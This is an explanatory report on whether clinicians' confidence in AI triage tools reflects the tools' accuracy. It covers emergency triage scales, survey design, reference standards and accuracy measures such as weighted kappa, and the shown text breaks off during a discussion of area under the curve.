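# Clinicians' Confidence in AI Triage Tools as a Signal of Their Accuracy

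## Triage, AI triage tools and what confidence could tell us

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, usually with little information. An AI triage tool is software that suggests an urgency level, a risk or a destination for a patient, and a clinician may accept or override the suggestion. Clinicians who work with such a tool soon form an impression of whether it makes them surer of their decisions. That impression is easy to collect and might be evidence that the tool is accurate, but it might also reflect other things, such as how polished the tool's explanations look.

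### One patient, five levels

If a 67-year-old man walks into an American emergency department with abdominal pain, the triage nurse will probably rate him on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) that two emergency physicians devised in 1998. The ESI is the most common triage scale in the country. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it, while *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) says only "over 70%".

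The nurse works through four decision points in order. At point A, she asks whether the man needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, which would put him at level 1. He is awake and talking, so she moves to point B and asks whether he is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. Any of these would mean level 2. He rates his pain at 6 out of 10, just under the 7 at which nurses should start to consider level 2, and nothing he describes suggests an emergency.

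At point C the nurse estimates how many types of resource he will need before doctors can admit, discharge or transfer him. Each type counts once, so three blood tests make one resource, while a blood test and a CT scan make two. Needing no resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3. She expects blood tests and a scan, so he is provisionally level 3.

Point D is a check on vital signs. The patient's heart rate is 108. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% means the nurse should reconsider the triage level. A high heart rate doesn't determine the level by itself, since pain alone can cause it. For abdominal pain, the choice between levels 2 and 3 can depend on vital signs, age and medical history, and his don't all support the same level. The nurse decides on level 3, and the patient goes back to the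 waiting room.

### Two errors with different costs

Suppose a scan three hours later shows a blocked artery to the bowel, and reviewers conclude that he belonged in level 2. The nurse's decision was then an undertriage, because she rated him as less urgent than he was according to the reference standard, the answer used to score a triage decision as right or wrong. If she had chosen level 2 for a man whose correct level was 3, that would have been an overtriage.

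Research cited by the Emergency Nurses Association found that up to 31% of patients with abdominal pain were undertriaged, as were 52% of those over 80. Across all complaints, overtriage is far more common than undertriage. Sax and colleagues compared the level the nurse assigned with what later happened to the patient in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments. A level 3 patient who went on to need a critical intervention such as mechanical ventilation counted as undertriaged, and one who used fewer than two types of resource counted as overtriaged. By these rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%.

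The 3.3% can matter more than the 28.9%, because the harm from an undertriage falls on one very sick person. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of three dangerous conditions, examined aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Earlier research put the death rate for tears in the chest near the heart at 0.5% to 2% for every hour after symptoms begin. After adjustment for differences between patients, those whom nurses had undertriaged waited 46 minutes for a scan order and spent 359 minutes in the department, compared with 37 and 295 minutes for correctly triaged patients. For one major type of heart attack, undertriage made almost no difference. Nurses in these departments order a heart tracing within minutes for anyone who might be having a heart attack, whatever the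 triage level, so a good protocol can prevent some of the harm from undertriage.

The harm from overtriage is spread across many patients. It takes beds and staff from sicker people and adds to crowding, which is itself associated with worse outcomes, as *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes. A tool can reduce one type of triage error while increasing the other. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) estimates that AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 emergency visits. These are projections from assumed rates, not observed results. Many hospitals would accept that trade, but the tool would look worse on a simple count of errors. Nurses might also feel safer with a tool that leans towards caution,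 even as their total number of errors rises.

### The tools, and who sees their output

The AI triage tools that nurses use most directly are risk models inside the hospital record. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that three US emergency departments adopted. The model uses age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and mode of arrival to estimate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will need admission. A high probability of either of the first two outcomes leads to a suggested triage level of 1 or 2, and the probability of admission sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the suggested level within seconds, with a short plain-language explanation, and may choose a different level.

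Language models work from text or speech instead of a fixed list of measurements. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, gave a model the clinical notes of two children at a time and had it pick the more urgent case. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* describes a model that predicted triage levels from recorded conversations between nurses and patients, using the 657 visits (out of 73,236) with complete recordings and data. Both studies used past visits, as is usual. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) criticizes earlier evaluations for giving models records that a nurse had already completed, since in real triage the facts emerge one by one in conversation. Studies that run a model on old records also can't measure clinicians' confidence in its suggestions,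 because no clinician acts on them.

Telephone and online intake tools are used outside the hospital. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 111 urgent-care service in England's National Health Service (NHS) runs on fixed question-and-answer rules, and that such systems may overtriage as a precaution when they have too little information. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* (Luo and Lu, 2026) calls the online version AI-powered, which suggests that people use the label loosely. Newer systems combine rules with machine learning. They use the patient's request and medical record to suggest an urgency and a route into care, and a human makes the final decision.

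The triage tool in the NHS App, the health service's patient app, adapts its questions to the patient's answers. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, it then either directs the patient to a service or passes information to clinicians so that they can prioritise. Clinicians' confidence can be evidence of the tool's accuracy only in the cases that reach a clinician. Even then, the clinician may receive a written summary with no suggested triage level, so their confidence may be about whether the summary is clear rather than whether a level is correct.

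The clinician's role also affects what a confidence rating means. A nurse who examines the patient before seeing the tool's suggestion can compare it with her own view. Luo and Lu worry that nurses increasingly just confirm an algorithm's decision. When a nurse in that position says she is confident, she may mean little more than that she saw no reason to object.

### Confidence, trust, reliance and accuracy

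The example of the man with abdominal pain helps distinguish four things that are easy to confuse. Suppose the department has a risk model that suggests level 2 for him.

Felt confidence is how sure a person says they are that a particular decision is correct. For example, a nurse might assign a patient triage level 3 and say she is 80% sure that it is the right level for him on this visit.

Trust is a nurse's general willingness to depend on the tool. She might want it on every shift and still think it is wrong about a particular patient. A nurse who distrusts the tool can also be very confident in a decision that it happens to support.

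Reliance is what a nurse does with the advice. If she was about to enter level 3, sees the suggested 2 and switches, she has relied on it. If she was going to enter 2 anyway, her agreement shows nothing about reliance. The final record is the same in both cases, so it is a poor guide to reliance on its own. Changes across a whole department are easier to see. In the three departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the share of patients whom nurses placed in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4% after the tool was introduced. Nurses were evidently triaging differently, but the shift doesn't show whether the new levels were correct.

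Accuracy is the share of answers that match the reference standard. If the tool's suggestion matches for 850 of 1,000 patients, the tool is 85% accurate. The nurses' final decisions on the same patients have their own accuracy, which may be higher or lower than the tool's, depending on which suggestions the nurses override.

### Two questions inside one phrase

Clinicians' confidence could signal accuracy in two ways. The between-tools question is whether staff feel surer with more accurate tools than with less accurate ones, which matters when a hospital chooses what to buy or whether to keep what it has. The case-by-case question is whether staff using a single tool feel surer on the cases it gets right than on those it gets wrong. If they do, a department could treat a nurse's doubt during a shift as a reason to look again at a patient.

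The answer to either question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. Imagine two hospitals, North and South, that both try Tool A and Tool B on 100 patients each. Tool A is right 90 times and Tool B 70 times. For simplicity, the nurses always follow the tool, so they make the same errors it does. After each patient, they rate how sure they are from 0 to 100%.

| Hospital and tool | Cases right | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Mean confidence overall |
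|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, Tool A | 90 of 100 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| North, Tool B | 70 of 100 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| South, Tool A | 90 of 100 | 82% | 62% | 80% |
| South, Tool B | 70 of 100 | 90% | 70% | 84% |

Nurses at North are more confident with the better tool, so a manager who chose between the tools using their ratings would buy the right one. With Tool B, their average confidence also equals the share of decisions they get right (this agreement is called calibration). But they are exactly as confident when the tool is wrong as when it is right, so their ratings don't help identify the 30 patients who need another look.

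South shows the reverse pattern. With both tools, nurses are on average 20 points less sure when the tool is wrong than when it is right, so a low rating is a useful warning about that patient. Confidence discrimination is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. But the nurses are surer overall with Tool B, so a manager who chose the tool with the higher average rating would buy the one that makes three times as many errors.

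In practice, nurses override the tool's suggestions, which complicates the case-by-case question. A nurse who rejects a bad suggestion and enters the correct level may rightly be very confident, so her high rating belongs to a case that the tool got wrong. Anyone who compares confidence with the tool's accuracy alone will wrongly conclude that the tool misled her.

The between-tools question has a different weakness, which is that there are seldom many tools to compare. A hospital that compares two products, or one product with no tool, has only one comparison, however many nurses fill in the form. If the more accurate product also has the nicer screen, the hospital can't tell from the ratings whether the nurses were responding to the accuracy or the screen.

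### Cheap answers and slow ones

Clinicians' confidence would matter less as a signal if hospitals could measure a triage tool's accuracy quickly, but measuring it is slow. Levin and colleagues used 170,723 visits from the 180 days before and 180 days after each of three departments adopted the tool, at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Their outcomes were length of stay and revenue, which hospitals already record, whereas the correct triage level has to be derived. To derive it, Sax and colleagues had five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agree on definitions, reviewed more than 400 patient records to get the automated scoring right, and reviewed another 200 to check it.

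A staff survey needs only an online form and perhaps a week, so staff impressions tend to be available before other evidence, and decisions are sometimes made without that evidence. After a trial of the NHS App tool at one general practice in Sussex, NHS England reported 29% fewer people queuing on the phone and steady patient satisfaction. In HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), a senior partner at the practice says that patients' answers give staff "a clearer picture before we respond". NHS England's July 2026 announcement contains no figure for how often the tool sent patients to the right place. The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months of the announcement, and every user of the app by April 2028.

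Staff also can't be expected to have noticed the errors themselves. Sax and colleagues counted 57,794 cases of undertriage that they classed as meaningful among 5.3 million visits, or about one in 92. Most were patients in levels 3 and 4 who turned out to need a critical intervention. A nurse might see one every few shifts, but she has moved on to other patients by the time the scan comes back and may never hear the result. Her opinion of the tool will therefore rest largely on other things, such as how often its suggestion matches what she already thought.

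## Choosing what to ask clinicians

A hospital that wants to compare its nurses' confidence with a triage tool's accuracy first has to decide what to ask them. "Do you feel confident with the tool?" is a poor choice because one nurse might answer about her own decisions, another about the tool's suggestions, and another about her ability to use the screen. Researchers have asked clinicians about at least five things, and each needs its own question.

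| Subject of the question | Sample question | What researchers can compare the answers with | What the answers can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own decision | "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the level you just entered is correct?" | Whether that level matches the reference standard | Whether the tool was right, if the nurse overrode it |
| Confidence in a recommendation | "What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the tool's suggested level for this patient is correct?" | Whether the suggested level matches the reference standard | Whether the nurse's own decision was right |
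| Trust in the tool | "I would depend on this tool on a busy shift" (agreement, 1 to 5) | How often nurses switch to its suggestions | Whether they switch for the right patients |
| Perceived ambiguity | "The information I have about this patient fits more than one triage level" (agreement, 1 to 5) | How much clinicians disagree when they rate the same patient separately | Which level is correct |
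| Perceived usefulness | "The tool helped me care for this patient" (agreement, 1 to 5) | Time per patient, or whether nurses keep using the tool | Whether decisions became more accurate |

Both confidence questions need to define "correct". A nurse who hesitates between levels 2 and 3 may be certain that the patient isn't a 5, so if asked only how sure she is, she could reasonably say "very". If the study will score her by whether expert reviewers would assign the same level, it is safer to ask her how likely that is.

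### The nurse's decision and the tool's suggestion

Asking people how confident they are in an AI's answer gets a different result from asking how confident they are in their own final answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 American adults, none of them in medical jobs, eight hard medical questions. Each came with a prepared AI answer, and half of those answers were wrong. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants' confidence averaged 4.21 in their own final answers and 3.41 in the AI's. They could search the web and reject the AI's answers, which may explain some of the gap.

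Professionals who assess children for autism showed the opposite pattern. Ohmoto, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Associated With Professionals' Context-Specific Trust in AI-Based Screening*, had 55 of them, mostly psychologists, therapists and nurses, watch two videos of a child drawing a triangle. Each video included an AI system's verdict of low or high risk, and expert clinicians had picked the two cases because they were hard to judge. Participants rated their confidence in their own judgement at 2.45 out of 7 and their trust in the AI's decision on that case at 3.84. The task was closer to triage than a medical quiz is, because participants sorted patients by risk on limited evidence, though nothing was urgent.

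Each extra point of confidence participants had in their own judgement also tended to go with about 0.3 points more trust in the AI's decision. Participants saw the AI's verdict before they answered either question, so it is hard to tell whether their confidence made them trust the AI more or the AI's verdict made them more confident. If a hospital mainly wants to know whether nurses can spot the tool's mistakes, it should ask them directly about the tool's suggestion.

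### Trust and usefulness

*The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence* used a trust scale with nurses that includes the item "I would rely on AI without hesitation." A nurse who strongly agrees makes no claim about any particular patient, so the answer can't be marked right or wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people follow an AI's correct advice and reject its incorrect advice. They conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people do this. Most of the studies used novices, so the conclusion rests on little evidence from experts, but the same reasoning applies to them.

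A single trust rating also averages over very different patients. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of 57 acute-care clinicians, of whom 75% trusted AI for stable patients on a ward. Only 44% trusted it for emergency patients who had no diagnosis yet, who are the patients a triage nurse sees. An overall rating could have made the clinicians look more trusting of AI at triage than they were.

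Researchers can narrow the question to one piece of advice. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, tested a scale that does this on 385 members of the British public. Each participant read a description of someone's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a non-emergency appointment and self-care, which is a layperson's version of triage. They then read an AI's advice and chose again. Switching towards the advice was more closely related to scores on the new scale than to scores on general trust scales, so the new scale is a better measure for studying reliance. It still doesn't measure accuracy, because switching counts as reliance whether the advice is good or bad.

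Nurses may have good reasons unrelated to accuracy for calling a tool useful, such as a summary that saves them typing. Asking "Did the tool improve your decision?" is risky because, to answer it, a nurse has to compare the triage level she entered with the one she would have entered without the tool, and know which was correct.

### Perceived ambiguity

Perceived ambiguity is how unclear or open to several interpretations a case seems to the person deciding. The idea comes from research on medical uncertainty, where Han, Babrow and colleagues, in *Uncertainty in health care*, define ambiguity as a lack of reliability, credibility or adequacy in the information about a risk. Simonovic, Taber and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence that perceptions of and tolerance for medical ambiguity are distinct constructs*, distinguish perceiving ambiguity, which is a judgement about the information, from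 tolerance, which is how a person reacts to it. The two were statistically independent among 3,433 American adults. A question for triage nurses should therefore be about the patient's information, not about whether the case makes them uneasy.

Uncertainty about an outcome is different from ambiguity. Han and colleagues use "uncertainty" for any conscious awareness of one's own ignorance, and its sources include ambiguity and probability, the randomness of what happens next. Clinicians in *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia* expressed both kinds to their patients. "How this will develop and how fast, I don't know either" is about probability, and no further test would settle it. "We have too little information yet to determine what is going on" is about ambiguity. Frost (2026) points out in *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties* that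 better information may reduce ambiguity. At triage, a man whose heart tracing clearly shows a heart attack is an unambiguous case, even though nobody can tell whether he will survive the week.

Low confidence is different again, because it depends on the nurse as well as the information. Suppose a patient with a simple wrist injury needs only an X-ray. A nurse in her first week may have all the facts and still be unsure of the level because she can't remember whether an X-ray counts as a resource. A veteran may agree that another patient's signs conflict and still be 90% sure of level 3, perhaps wrongly, because she has seen hundreds of similar patients. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine*, a systematic review, describes diagnostic uncertainty as a perception that varies with training, past experience and tolerance of risk, so a clinician's rating of uncertainty partly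 reflects those factors.

"Difficulty" is a looser word that could cover any of this. Han and colleagues list complexity as a further source of uncertainty, and a patient with six illnesses and fourteen medicines can be hard to triage even when the record is complete. It also matters whether the diagnosis or the urgency is ambiguous. A newly confused woman might have an infection, a stroke or a drug reaction, but her urgency is clear because new confusion puts her in level 2 whatever the cause.

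### Removing ambiguity and hiding it

If nurses report less ambiguity with a tool than without it, that can be a good or bad sign. Suppose a 74-year-old woman has tripped and hit her head. She feels well, and she takes "something for her heart" but can't remember its name. If it is a blood thinner, bleeding inside the skull is a much more serious worry, and she should probably be in level 2. If it isn't, level 3 may be fine. The tool finds a blood thinner prescription in the patient's record, dispensed nine days ago, and shows it to the nurse. The nurse's ambiguity rating falls from 4 to 2, as it should, because she now has the fact she needed to choose a level.

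The 67-year-old man with abdominal pain has signs that don't all support the same level. Suppose a tool displays "Level 3. Raised heart rate is consistent with pain," and the nurse's ambiguity rating again falls from 4 to 2. She already knew his heart rate and pain score, and she knew that pain can raise the heart rate. The blocked artery he turned out to have can also raise it. The tool's message gives only one reading of the signs, which conflict as much as before.

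The ratings are identical in the two cases, so researchers could tell them apart by asking a follow-up question, "What do you know about this patient now that you didn't know before?" The first nurse can name the drug, but the second can only repeat the tool's output.

If the tool is right for 90% of patients like him, its suggestion of level 3 is still evidence for level 3, and a nurse who knows the tool's record can reasonably become more confident. But she shouldn't conclude that his signs are clear. Researchers can detect this difference if they ask about confidence and ambiguity separately, but not if they ask only how clear the decision felt.

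### Percentages, agreement scales and timing

Many surveys offer a statement such as "I am confident in this decision" and five boxes from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A survey can instead ask for the chance, from 0 to 100%, that the decision is correct.

The five boxes are quick, and they put decisions in a useful order. Tekin and Roediger (2017), in *The range of confidence scales*, had students memorise words or faces, then say which test items they had seen. The students rated their confidence on a scale of 4, 5, 20 or 100 points. Accuracy rose with confidence in much the same way on all four scales. When students said they recognised a word, they were right about 88% of the time if their rating was in the top fifth of the scale and 44% if it was in the bottom two fifths. *The relationship between confidence and accuracy* likewise found that adding numbers to a scale labelled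 in words made no difference. These were simple tests with far more answers per person than a triage study could collect, but they suggest that a coarse scale is good enough for finding the less reliable decisions.

A confidence rating isn't enough to measure calibration, which compares the stated chance of being correct with the share of decisions that were correct, so the question has to ask for a chance. Students who chose the top rating were right 88% of the time. That makes them overconfident if the rating means "certain" and perhaps underconfident if it means "fairly sure", and we can't tell from the scale which it means. An analyst who converts 4 out of 5 into 80% is making up the number. Using a 100-point scale doesn't solve this by itself. Tekin and Roediger's longest scale ran from "not confident at all" to "totally confident", so a student who entered 60 wasn't claiming to be right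 60 times out of 100.

It also helps to explain the low end of the scale. A nurse who enters 0% is saying she knows the level she chose is wrong. With only two options, such as urgent and not urgent, a pure guess corresponds to 50%. Steps of 5 or 10 points are precise enough, since Tekin and Roediger note that people in an earlier experiment with a 99-point scale often answered in multiples of 5.

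When clinicians are asked matters as much as the scale they answer on. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning rated their confidence in their own answers at 3.96 on average, compared with 4.25 for those who saw no scores. The questionnaire at the end of the study showed no significant difference between the groups. That questionnaire covered trust and other views of the system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, but a study that used only the questionnaire would have missed the difference in confidence. One participant who wrote at the end that they were "very confident in their final answers" had got 50% of them right, the score expected from guessing on two-option questions.

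Even a percentage can mislead if researchers collect it only once. Suppose a nurse triages ten patients. She is 100% sure about five of them and gets three right, and she is 60% sure about the other five and gets all five right. At the end of the shift, she correctly estimates that 80% of her decisions were right. Researchers who had only that estimate wouldn't know that she was wrong about two of the five patients she was certain of. Ratings for each decision would show this, which is why researchers who calculate calibration, as in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), collect self-confidence decision by decision.

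### Physicians who credited the AI with their confidence

Small changes in wording can alter a study's result. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) had 420 American family and internal medicine physicians read a written case involving an AI tool called MedAssist. The physicians then rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement with two statements about the same decision: "I am confident in this decision" and "The MedAssist result improved the confidence I have in my final decision."

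The survey ran from May 2023 to January 2024 and used a sequential multiple-assignment randomized trial (SMART) vignette. Physicians read the case in stages, and at each stage the software randomly assigned them one of two versions, adjusting the odds to keep the groups balanced. The patient was a 33-year-old woman who might need either an antidepressant or a referral for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Physicians read either a five-sentence description of MedAssist or a ten-sentence one that also covered its training data and gave a measure of its accuracy. MedAssist then either recommended treatment or didn't.

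Physicians with prior exposure to AI, meaning that they had used it in research or practice or could at least partly explain how it works, agreed 0.27 points more than other physicians that MedAssist had improved their confidence. On "I am confident in this decision", the two groups differed by only 0.04 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their abstract, Kim and colleagues report an association between exposure and physicians' "confidence in their decisions", but only the second statement measured that directly. Physicians with prior exposure probably gave the AI more credit for their confidence without being more confident. Kim and colleagues didn't test the two statements against each other, so part of the gap between the two results may be due to chance.

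The longer description of the tool raised agreement with "I am confident in this decision" by 0.14 points and left agreement with the other statement roughly unchanged, though the rise was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

The survey can't show whether MedAssist changed the physicians' confidence, because every physician saw an AI result. It also can't show whether any change would have been deserved, because nobody scored their decisions as right or wrong. The task also differed from triage because the physicians had no real patient or waiting room, although deciding whether to refer someone is a decision about where a patient should go. A hospital that wants to know whether its tool raises confidence would do better to collect plain confidence ratings with and without the tool and calculate the difference.

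### Nurses' accounts of gained confidence

Interviews can explain why clinicians feel more confident, but it is easy to read too much into them. In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026) surveyed 210 intensive care nurses in six Egyptian hospitals between December 2024 and February 2025 and interviewed 14. Thirteen of the 14 said AI-related tools supported their clinical decisions, and one spoke of "reducing diagnostic errors and increasing confidence in decision-making". Intensive care patients are constantly monitored, so these nurses had far more information than a triage nurse gets.

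Alanazi and colleagues warn that such accounts "do not demonstrate an objective improvement in decision quality". They had no record of which decisions were right. Their questionnaire's decision-making score measures whether a nurse leans towards intuition or analysis, not the quality of their decisions. Once the analysis allowed for experience, education and other factors, the score had no statistically significant association with the study's outcome, which was how often nurses reported missed care. The caution is justified, since clinicians' confidence can rise without a matching gain in accuracy, as it did in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026).

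Some of the nurses also praised barcode scanners and infusion pumps with built-in dose limits. Alanazi and colleagues counted these as AI only if they had some predictive or adaptive function. If a hospital asks staff about "AI", they may answer about a different device, so the question should name the tool.

A triage study could copy how the interviewers asked nurses about a tool. They asked how it had shaped a nurse's confidence in a specific situation and followed up with "Can you give an example?" A reviewer can then use the patient's record to check whether the decision was correct. The examples will still favour the tool, because nurses can remember errors that an alert caught but not errors that neither they nor the tool noticed.

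## Establishing the right triage answer and the tool's accuracy

Researchers can check a nurse's confidence in a triage level only if they know which level was right. No laboratory test shows that a patient belonged in level 2, so researchers have to rely instead on the judgement of an expert panel, the written triage guideline, or what later happened to the patient. Their choice can change which tool looks more accurate and which nurses look overconfident.

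### Panels, guidelines and outcomes

To establish the right triage level, an expert panel rates the same patients again. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, two emergency nurses with more than ten years' experience independently rated 236 past visits to a Hong Kong hospital, and a third senior nurse settled their disagreements. They saw only the triage nurse's notes, without the level that nurse had chosen. This takes a lot of expert time, so samples tend to be small. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a study protocol, describes a version that takes even more, in which trained experts at seven centres watch triage as it happens. An expert in the room can notice that a patient is pale and sweating, which the notes might leave out.

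A panel will be wrong whenever its members share a mistaken habit, and scoring tools against it favours those that imitate experienced nurses. The Hong Kong tool looks up the local triage guideline and similar past patients at the same hospital before it suggests a level. Its language model, DeepSeek-V3, matched the panel on 80.2% of visits with this look-up and 54.2% without it. Part of that gain may come from learning local custom rather than judging urgency better.

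Some studies save money by treating the triage level assigned by the original clinician as the right answer. A tool then can't score better than the clinician, because every disagreement counts as the tool's error.

A written guideline lets outsiders check the reasoning behind each answer, though someone still has to apply the guideline to each patient. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 short cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* and supported their answers with 85 guideline citations from 58 professional societies and other expert bodies. Three physicians then independently chose triage levels for the cases, using the guidelines and their own expertise, and agreed closely.

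Guidelines can't establish the right triage answer when their rules don't determine one. For example, decision point B of the ESI is whether the patient is in a high-risk situation, which Sax and colleagues describe as a subjective judgement. Using a guideline as the standard also favours tools that follow the same rules, including language models whose instructions contain them.

Later events, such as intensive care, emergency surgery or death, take little work to count once researchers have written and checked the scoring rules. Sax and colleagues scored 5.3 million visits this way. But a patient can get worse unexpectedly after a correct decision, and prompt treatment can prevent the event that would have shown the patient was urgent. If a nurse puts a woman with a severe allergic reaction in level 2 and quick treatment lets her go home, researchers who count only intensive care and death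 will record her as overtriaged. Resource use also depends partly on the doctor's habits. Sax and colleagues cite research in which emergency physicians differed twofold in resource use and admissions.

Judging triage by patient outcomes favours risk models, since developers often train them to predict those same outcomes. Measured accuracy also depends on how an error is defined. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest rate may be partly due to a definition that counted only errors that could cause harm.

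### A patient who was level 3 and level 2

Suppose a 58-year-old woman who takes insulin arrives after vomiting all morning. She is alert, and her vital signs and blood sugar are normal. The triage nurse expects blood tests and fluids through a drip, so she enters level 3 and says she is 90% sure. Two experienced nurses who review the same information also choose level 3.

Two hours later, the woman becomes drowsy in the waiting room. Her blood sugar has fallen dangerously low, and a doctor injects concentrated glucose. Under Sax and colleagues' rules, that injection is a critical intervention, so the nurse undertriaged a level 2 patient. A tool that suggested level 3 was right according to the panel but wrong according to the outcome, so whether the nurse's 90% confidence looks justified depends on the standard used.

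Patients like her are common in the Californian data. Among the level 3 visits that Sax and colleagues counted as undertriage, 24,181 involved a drug from their second-highest tier of critical medicines. In about half of these the drug was concentrated glucose, and more than half of those patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, another drug that lowers blood sugar. Sax and colleagues suggest that assigning such patients to level 2 might get their blood sugar checked earlier. The panel's answer may therefore be reasonable for this woman but a poor rule for patients like her. If only one in fifty of them needed the injection, though, level 3 might be the better rule.

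The Hong Kong study compared triage decisions for the same patients with both the panel's ratings and the patients' outcomes. Of the 226 patients with follow-up, 130 needed substantial acute treatment or a hospital bed, or had a life-threatening illness. Nurses had placed 117 of these 130 in the three most urgent categories. DeepSeek-V3 without the look-up, which had disagreed with the panel on almost half of all visits, placed 122 of them there. It also placed 30 of the 96 low-risk patients in those categories, compared with the nurses' 18. A hospital that checked only agreement with the panel would have concluded that this version of the tool was poor, without learning that it was mostly too cautious.

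For a study of confidence, a panel that sees only the information available at triage is probably a fairer main standard than patient outcomes, since a nurse can't be blamed for missing what no one could have foreseen. Outcomes are still worth adding as a second score, because a panel can't catch a mistake that all its members would make.

### What each accuracy figure measures

Exact agreement is the share of the tool's levels that match the reference standard. It is easy to understand, but it can make a useless tool look decent. Nurses in Sax and colleagues' study put 61.4% of patients in level 3, so a program that gave everyone level 3 would have matched the nurses' levels for 61.4% of patients. Exact agreement also counts an error of one level the same as an error of four.

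Weighted kappa deals with both problems. In the version most triage studies use, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two levels, so an error of one level costs 1 point, two levels cost 4 and three cost 9. The analyst then works out what the total penalty would be, on average, if someone shuffled the tool's levels at random among the patients:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty ÷ penalty expected by chance)

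Suppose a tool is one level off for 30 of 100 patients and two levels off for another 5. Its penalty is 30 × 1 + 5 × 4 = 50. If shuffling gives an average penalty of 200, weighted kappa is 1 − 50/200 = 0.75. Perfect agreement gives 1. The program that puts everyone in level 3 gets 0, because shuffling identical levels doesn't change the penalty.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) calculated both figures for seven general-purpose language models. It used the records of 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, and treated the ESI levels that 25 emergency physicians had assigned as the patients arrived as the right answers.

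| Model | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.304 |
| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.261 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 |

DeepSeek and Gemini have almost the same kappa, although DeepSeek matched the physicians' triage levels far more often. Gemini and GPT-5 Instant matched them about equally often, but Gemini's kappa is much higher because its levels tended to rise and fall with the physicians' even when they didn't match. On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did.

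These figures leave out patients for whom a model gave an unusable answer, such as a clinic that doesn't exist. That removed 9.6% of patients for DeepSeek and 2.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. A real department would have to triage those patients too, so the figures slightly overstate DeepSeek's lead. Even DeepSeek's kappa is well below the kappa of 0.887 between the two Hong Kong nurses, although the hospitals and triage scales differ.

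Sensitivity for critical illness is the share of critically ill patients whom a tool places in an urgent level. It shows how often the tool misses the sickest patients, which exact agreement and kappa do not. Counting levels 1 and 2 as urgent, Sax and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 65.9% for nurses using version 4 of the ESI, which a newer version has since replaced. A tool could reach 100% by placing everyone in level 1, so sensitivity should be read with specificity, the share of other patients whom the tool keeps out of the urgent levels. Specificity for the same nurses was 83.4%.

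It helps to set acceptable error rates in advance. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set limits of 5% for undertriage of urgent cases and 30% for overtriage. The tool undertriaged 6.9% of urgent cases and overtriaged 11.0% of less urgent ones, so it met the overtriage limit but exceeded the limit for undertriage, the more dangerous error.

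### Why a high area under the curve isn't enough

Many risk models give each patient a score instead of a triage level, and researchers usually summarise their accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the tool gave a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible cut-off.

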